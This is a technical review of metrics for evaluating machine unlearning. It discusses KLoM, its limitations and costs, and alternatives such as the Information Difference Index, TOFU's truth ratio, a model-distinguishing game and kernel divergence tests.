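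*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) uses KLoM as its main measure. The team, from EPFL in Switzerland, followed Georgiev and colleagues in comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 oracles and reporting 95th percentiles. They also used the same main network, dataset and method of choosing forget sets. Their study therefore closely replicates the earlier results for gradient ascent, but provides less evidence about how KLoM behaves in new settings.

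They tested plain gradient ascent and a version that adds ordinary training on the retain set after the ascent steps in each pass. Across a large grid of settings, most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it. The outcome depended on the forget set:

- On images with a strong influence on the model, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- On random images, some gradient ascent runs improved the forget-set score but damaged the model considerably.
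- On one coherent set, some runs of the combined method improved the forget-set score without breaking the model. They cost about 25% of a full retraining, to forget 0.2% of the data.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues blame the similarity between forgotten and retained data. The argument is simplest for a random forget set $\mathcal{F}$. An oracle has never seen those images, so to the oracle they are just like test images. If $Acc_{\mathcal{T}}$ is its accuracy on the test distribution and $Acc_{\mathcal{F}}$ its accuracy on the forget set, then

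$$P\big(|Acc_{\mathcal{T}} - Acc_{\mathcal{F}}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|\mathcal{F}|\epsilon^2}.$$

An oracle that gets 88% of test images right will also get about 88% of the forgotten images right. For 1,000 randomly chosen forgotten images, the chance that the two figures differ by five points or more is at most about 1.3%. A method that keeps lowering accuracy on the forgotten images below 88% is therefore moving away from the oracle.

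They also give a toy example in which four training points are identical and the owner wants to forget two of them. Retraining would still use the other two. But gradient descent on the retained pair and ascent on the forgotten pair cancel out, so the model learns as if all four were gone and settles on a boundary that misclassifies the two retained points. Further training on the retain set might not fix this, because the model can be stuck in a local minimum.

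### Choosing settings by the final score

When the forget set was just ten random images, a few gradient ascent runs reached good scores without breaking the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this success an illusion because, to get such a result in practice, a developer would have to know the right learning rate and when to stop. The researchers could identify the good runs only because they had already scored every run against the oracles.

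They warn that with a small enough forget set and a large enough grid of settings, even plain gradient ascent will seem to work. They want researchers to decide in advance how they will choose settings, or at least to choose them without looking at the final metric.

That warning also applies to the 2024 experiments. For each older method and each forget set, Georgiev and colleagues searched a hyperparameter grid and reported the best KLoM scores. For SCRUB, the grid in the ICLR version has up to 360 combinations. A company couldn't copy this procedure without training the oracles that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

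However, the selection favoured DMM's competitors. After an initial search, Georgiev and colleagues kept DMM's settings fixed across all forget sets, apart from the number of passes and the size of the retain sample. They chose the older methods' settings for each forget set after seeing the results, and those methods still did worse. This makes DMM's lead more convincing, but it also means that the published scores for the older methods are probably better than a user would get.

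### KLoM with ten models

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) of Purdue University study whether an optimiser called SAM improves unlearning compared with SGD, the standard optimiser. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. They use KLoM only as a supplementary check.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and made three forget sets from images that models memorise to a high, medium or low degree. The unlearning method combined descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. For KLoM they used ten models on each side and ten bins. These are the mean scores for models originally trained with SGD:

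| Memorisation | Optimiser for unlearning | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SGD | 0.129 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| High | SAM | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.108 |
| Medium | SGD | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.126 |
| Medium | SAM | 0.159 | 0.033 | 0.098 |
| Low | SGD | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.127 |
| Low | SAM | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.109 |

Tang and Khanna emphasise the overall average, which falls from 0.097 with SGD to 0.083 with SAM, and report that the 95th percentiles also improve. But the forget set makes up only a third of that average, and they acknowledge that SAM made the forget-set scores worse for the two harder forget sets. The gain comes mostly from the retain and test sets, so on this evidence SAM is better at preserving a model than at making it forget.

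Even that reading is uncertain with ten models on each side, because a single oracle in a bin without unlearned models adds 0.92 to an image's score (assuming the usual stand-in value for empty bins). A mean of 0.13 is possible only if this happened on a small minority of images. For most images, then, the margins probably fell in one or two wide bins, where KLoM can't detect much. The table also doesn't score one batch of retrained models against another, so a reader can't tell how much of any figure is noise.

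Tang and Khanna's scores are means, while the 2.88 and 0.62 from Living-17 are 95th percentiles. The number of models, the number of bins, the network and the dataset also differ, so the scores don't show that Tang and Khanna's models unlearned better. Comparisons within their table are safer, except those involving the models they originally trained with SAM, which they scored against oracles trained with SGD.

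## What can a good KLoM score miss, and what does it cost?

More models and better bins would make KLoM scores more reliable, but the scores would still measure only the margin, one example at a time. Two groups of models can have the same margin distribution on every example and still differ in important ways.

### Differences that the margin hides

The margin doesn't depend on which wrong class gets the most probability. Suppose the oracles give a photo an 84% probability of "dog" and 11% of "cat", while the unlearned models give it 84% for "dog" and 11% for "horse". The margins match under either formula, so KLoM misses the difference.

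KLoM also misses how a model's margins on different photos are related. Suppose half the oracles have a high margin on both of two nearly identical photos, and the other half have a low margin on both. Every unlearned model has a high margin on one photo and a low margin on the other, and each photo is the high one equally often. For either photo alone, both groups split evenly between high and low, so both KLoM scores are zero. But anyone who sees both margins can always tell which group a model came from.

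Small differences also add up across photos. If the margins in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a KL divergence of 0.05 means their centres are about 0.32 standard deviations apart. An attacker who sees one margin and guesses the group is right about 56% of the time. With 100 photos whose margins vary independently, the attacker is right about 94% of the time. KLoM could easily miss a divergence of 0.05, because a perfect method can get a larger score than that by chance.

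KLoM also cannot certify the one model that a company releases, but the oracles allow a rough check. If the released model's margin on a photo falls outside the range of all 100 oracles' margins, that is suspicious, because a new oracle's margin would fall outside it only about 2% of the time. A margin inside the range is only weak evidence of unlearning, since the original model's margin might fall there too.

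### Forgotten data in the inner layers

KLoM uses only a model's final outputs. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, show how much a model can retain even when its outputs look reasonably good. To make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 forget one class, they used a deliberately superficial method called head distillation. It freezes every layer except the last, then trains that layer to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity.

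Head distillation took about six seconds, while five published methods took three to six and a half minutes. It still came closest to a retrained model on a membership inference attack, and second closest on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that compares the models' outputs.

Head distillation came closest to the retrained model in this comparison, but the two still differed considerably. The attack succeeded about 2% of the time after head distillation and 11% of the time on the retrained model, and three methods in a longer comparison came closer to the retrained model's rate. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.52, where identical outputs would give zero. The experiment shows that these tests can rank a superficial method above serious ones, but not that the superficial method matched retraining.

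A second experiment shows more directly what the inner layers retained. Jeon and colleagues replaced each model's last layer with a random one, froze the rest, and trained the new layer on a random 2% of the full training data, which would include about 100 images of the forgotten class. The new layer classified more than 82% of that class's test images correctly when it used the inner layers from three published unlearning methods, compared with at most 41% when it used those of the retrained model.

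Their Information Difference Index (IDI) puts a number on what remains. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features that layer $\ell$ produces for that image. With $u$, $r$ and $o$ marking the unlearned, retrained and original models,

$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{u};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{o};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]}.$$

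The IDI subtracts the retrained model's information because even a network that never trained on a class can partly separate its images from the others. Suppose the layers' information adds up to 1.2 for the retrained model, 1.5 for the original and 1.4 for the unlearned one. The IDI is then (1.4 − 1.2)/(1.5 − 1.2), or about 0.67, so two thirds of the extra information remains. An IDI of 1 means the unlearned model holds as much information as the original, and a negative value means it holds less than the retrained model.

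To estimate the information at a given layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, reset the later layers, and train them to tell forgotten images from retained ones. They do this only for the network's later blocks, because the early blocks hardly differ between the original and retrained models.

Head distillation has an IDI of exactly 1. On the same task, gradient ascent scored 0.33 and SCRUB scored −0.06. SalUn, a published method with nearly perfect accuracy figures, scored 0.94. Jeon and colleagues' method, COLA, scored 0.01, but they designed it to erase the kind of information that IDI measures, so the comparison favours COLA.

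An IDI of zero does not prove that a model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, although Jeon and colleagues say it indicates this. The two models can hold the same amount of information in different forms, and a surplus in one layer can cancel a shortage in another.

They didn't test KLoM, so applying their criticism to it is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because no measure computed only from final outputs can detect features that don't affect those outputs. DM-Direct, the variant of DMM that leaves the original weights unchanged, scored well on KLoM. It is unclear whether head distillation would too, and its Jensen–Shannon result suggests it might not.

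### Is matching the outputs enough?

KLoM's defenders can reply that it measures what its creators intended. Georgiev and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as producing a model whose outputs are statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model's. If a photo company keeps its classifier on its own servers and returns only predictions, users never see the inner layers.

The reply is weaker if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then train a new last layer, as Jeon and colleagues did. Georgiev and colleagues change the weights, instead of relying on DM-Direct, partly because a developer may want to share the model so that others can fine-tune it for new tasks. But KLoM can't show whether DMM's changes removed any of the information that DM-Direct leaves in place, so someone who plans to release weights needs another test for that.

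### Counting the training runs

For nine forget sets with 100 models on each side, an evaluator has to train 1,000 models. The evaluator can reuse the 100 models trained on all the data for every forget set, but each forget set needs its own 100 oracles. The evaluator also has to do 100 unlearning runs for every combination of method, setting and forget set. Georgiev and colleagues' grid for gradient ascent has 15 settings, so trying every setting on all 100 models for all nine forget sets would take 13,500 separate runs.

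Georgiev and colleagues list lower compute as an advantage of KLoM, since it needs about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA (50 base models with 40 forget sets each). Those figures exclude training, for which KLoM needs 200 models for a single forget set, while their version of U-LiRA needs only 50 models, trained on half the data, and no oracles.

Which test takes less compute depends on how many methods the evaluator compares. The totals below assume that one unlearning run takes 5% as much compute as a full training run, and they are in units of full training runs:

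| | KLoM, one forget set | U-LiRA, 50 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 | 25 |
| Unlearning, per method and setting | 5 | 100 |
| Total for one method | 205 | 125 |
| Total for two methods | 210 | 225 |
| Total for ten methods | 250 | 1,025 |

KLoM suits a benchmark that tests many methods on the same forget sets, because the methods can all share the oracles. It is a poor fit for a company that wants to check one method on a new deletion request.

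The training is feasible for small networks on CIFAR-10, but not for much larger ones. Jeon and colleagues report about 44 hours to retrain a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without five of its classes. At that speed, training the 200 models for one forget set one after another on the same hardware would take about a year, and the 1,000 models for nine forget sets would take about five years.

### Why language models need a different test

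Hayes and colleagues cite a cost of 100 million dollars for training GPT-4, and at that price 200 training runs would cost 20 billion dollars. An evaluator could use fewer models, but the score becomes very noisy with ten on each side of the comparison.

The margin is also a problem for language models. An image in CIFAR-10 has one correct label, but a language model can express the same fact in many ways, so a low probability for one wording doesn't mean the model has forgotten the fact.

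In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoid repeating the original training by adding the knowledge to be forgotten themselves. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned existing language models on the result. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. Since no model knew these authors before, the reference model only has to be fine-tuned on the remaining ones.

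For each question $q$, they compare a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer with a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same style:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents adjust for each answer's length in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. If the adjusted probabilities average 0.2 for the wrong answers and 0.5 for the right one, this "truth ratio" is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A model with no information about the author should give a ratio nearer 1.

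*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the final score, forget quality, as the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the unlearned model's truth ratios over all the forget-set questions with those of a model never trained on the forget set, and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference. *TULIP* (2026) still uses this score.

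KLoM compares many models on one example at a time, whereas TOFU compares two models over many questions. TOFU therefore needs far less compute, but its score can't separate the effect of unlearning from ordinary variation between training runs. The score also doesn't depend on which ratio belongs to which question. If the unlearned model had the same ratios as the reference model but on different questions, forget quality would be perfect even if the ratio for every question was wrong.

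A high p-value is also easier to get with fewer questions. At the usual 5% level, the test misses gaps of up to about 30 percentage points with 2 forgotten authors (40 questions) and up to about 10 points with 20 authors (400 questions). Forget quality also depends significantly on whether the test uses the original answer or a paraphrase, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

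A developer could combine the two designs by fine-tuning 100 small language models on each side and comparing their truth ratios one question at a time. That would be a KLoM-style test for knowledge added in fine-tuning, but it wouldn't help with data from the original training run, where the oracles would still take as much compute to train.

### Can an attacker recognise the unlearned model?

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) define unlearning through a game in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* An attacker chooses the training data, receives the original model, and then picks a forget set. A challenger unlearns the forget set from the original model and also retrains a control model without that set. The attacker receives both models in random order and must tell which is which. In one version the attacker sees the weights, and in the other the attacker can only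 query the models. The unlearning method passes if no efficient attacker does more than negligibly better than chance.

One of their attacks also uses KL divergence, but differently from KLoM. For a candidate model $M$ and the original model $M_o$, it computes

$$\mathrm{KLDScore} = \sum_{x \in S_F} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x+\text{noise}) \,\|\, M_o(x+\text{noise})\big).$$

Here each distribution is one model's class probabilities for one image. Unlike KLoM, the score therefore covers all the classes and adds up evidence across the forget set. Unlearned models usually stay much closer to the original model than retrained models do, which makes the two distinguishable.

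Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, running 128 trials for each forget-set size. The attacker won more than 60% of the time at every size, more often on larger forget sets, and always when the forget set was a whole class.

A method with a perfect KLoM score can still fail the game. KLoM pools the unlearned models without matching each one to its original model, but the attacker has that original. If the unlearning procedure is deterministic, the attacker can run it on the original and see which candidate matches. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can pass when training is random, and three of the four methods they tested are deterministic.

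Losing the game shows that an attacker can recognise a model as a descendant of the original, but not that the model reveals anything about the forgotten photos. Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker is very strong, since it already has those photos and the original model. The test also requires retraining, because every trial with a new forget set needs a new control model.

### Is the model closer to the oracles or to the original?

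Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, start from the formal definition of unlearning. Their main tool, the hockey-stick divergence, is the largest value of $P(\mathcal{O}) - e^{\varepsilon}Q(\mathcal{O})$ over all properties $\mathcal{O}$. It is zero exactly when the definition's inequality holds in that direction with δ = 0. They estimate it without binning the samples, using 500 from each distribution by default. In their unlearning experiment, each sample is ten numbers, so the test can detect relationships that a single margin can't capture.

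In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier, applied simplified unlearning methods to ten random images, and compared the results with retrained models. With ε = 0, the hockey-stick test rejected every method every time. It also rejected models retrained from scratch on the right data but with a different batch size or half as many training steps. Ribero calls these rejections false positives because the retrained models never saw the forgotten images.

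KLoM can have the same problem when the oracles' training recipe differs from the original models', but its score is graded, so a small difference in recipe doesn't necessarily cause a failed test.

Ribero and colleagues propose a relative test that compares a method's models with both the original and the retrained ones. It measures distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions, and rejects the method only if there is good evidence that its models are closer to the original. Both kinds of unusual retraining now passed every time. Fine-tuning, pruning and a method that dampens selected weights failed every time, while training on random labels passed. Ribero and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking because they used simplified versions of these methods.

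The relative test needs samples from the original, unlearned and retrained models, so it still requires oracles. It tolerates differences in training recipe better than KLoM does, but passing it is weaker evidence of unlearning. A method can pass when its models have moved only slightly more than halfway from the original to the oracles, even though much of the forgotten data's influence remains.
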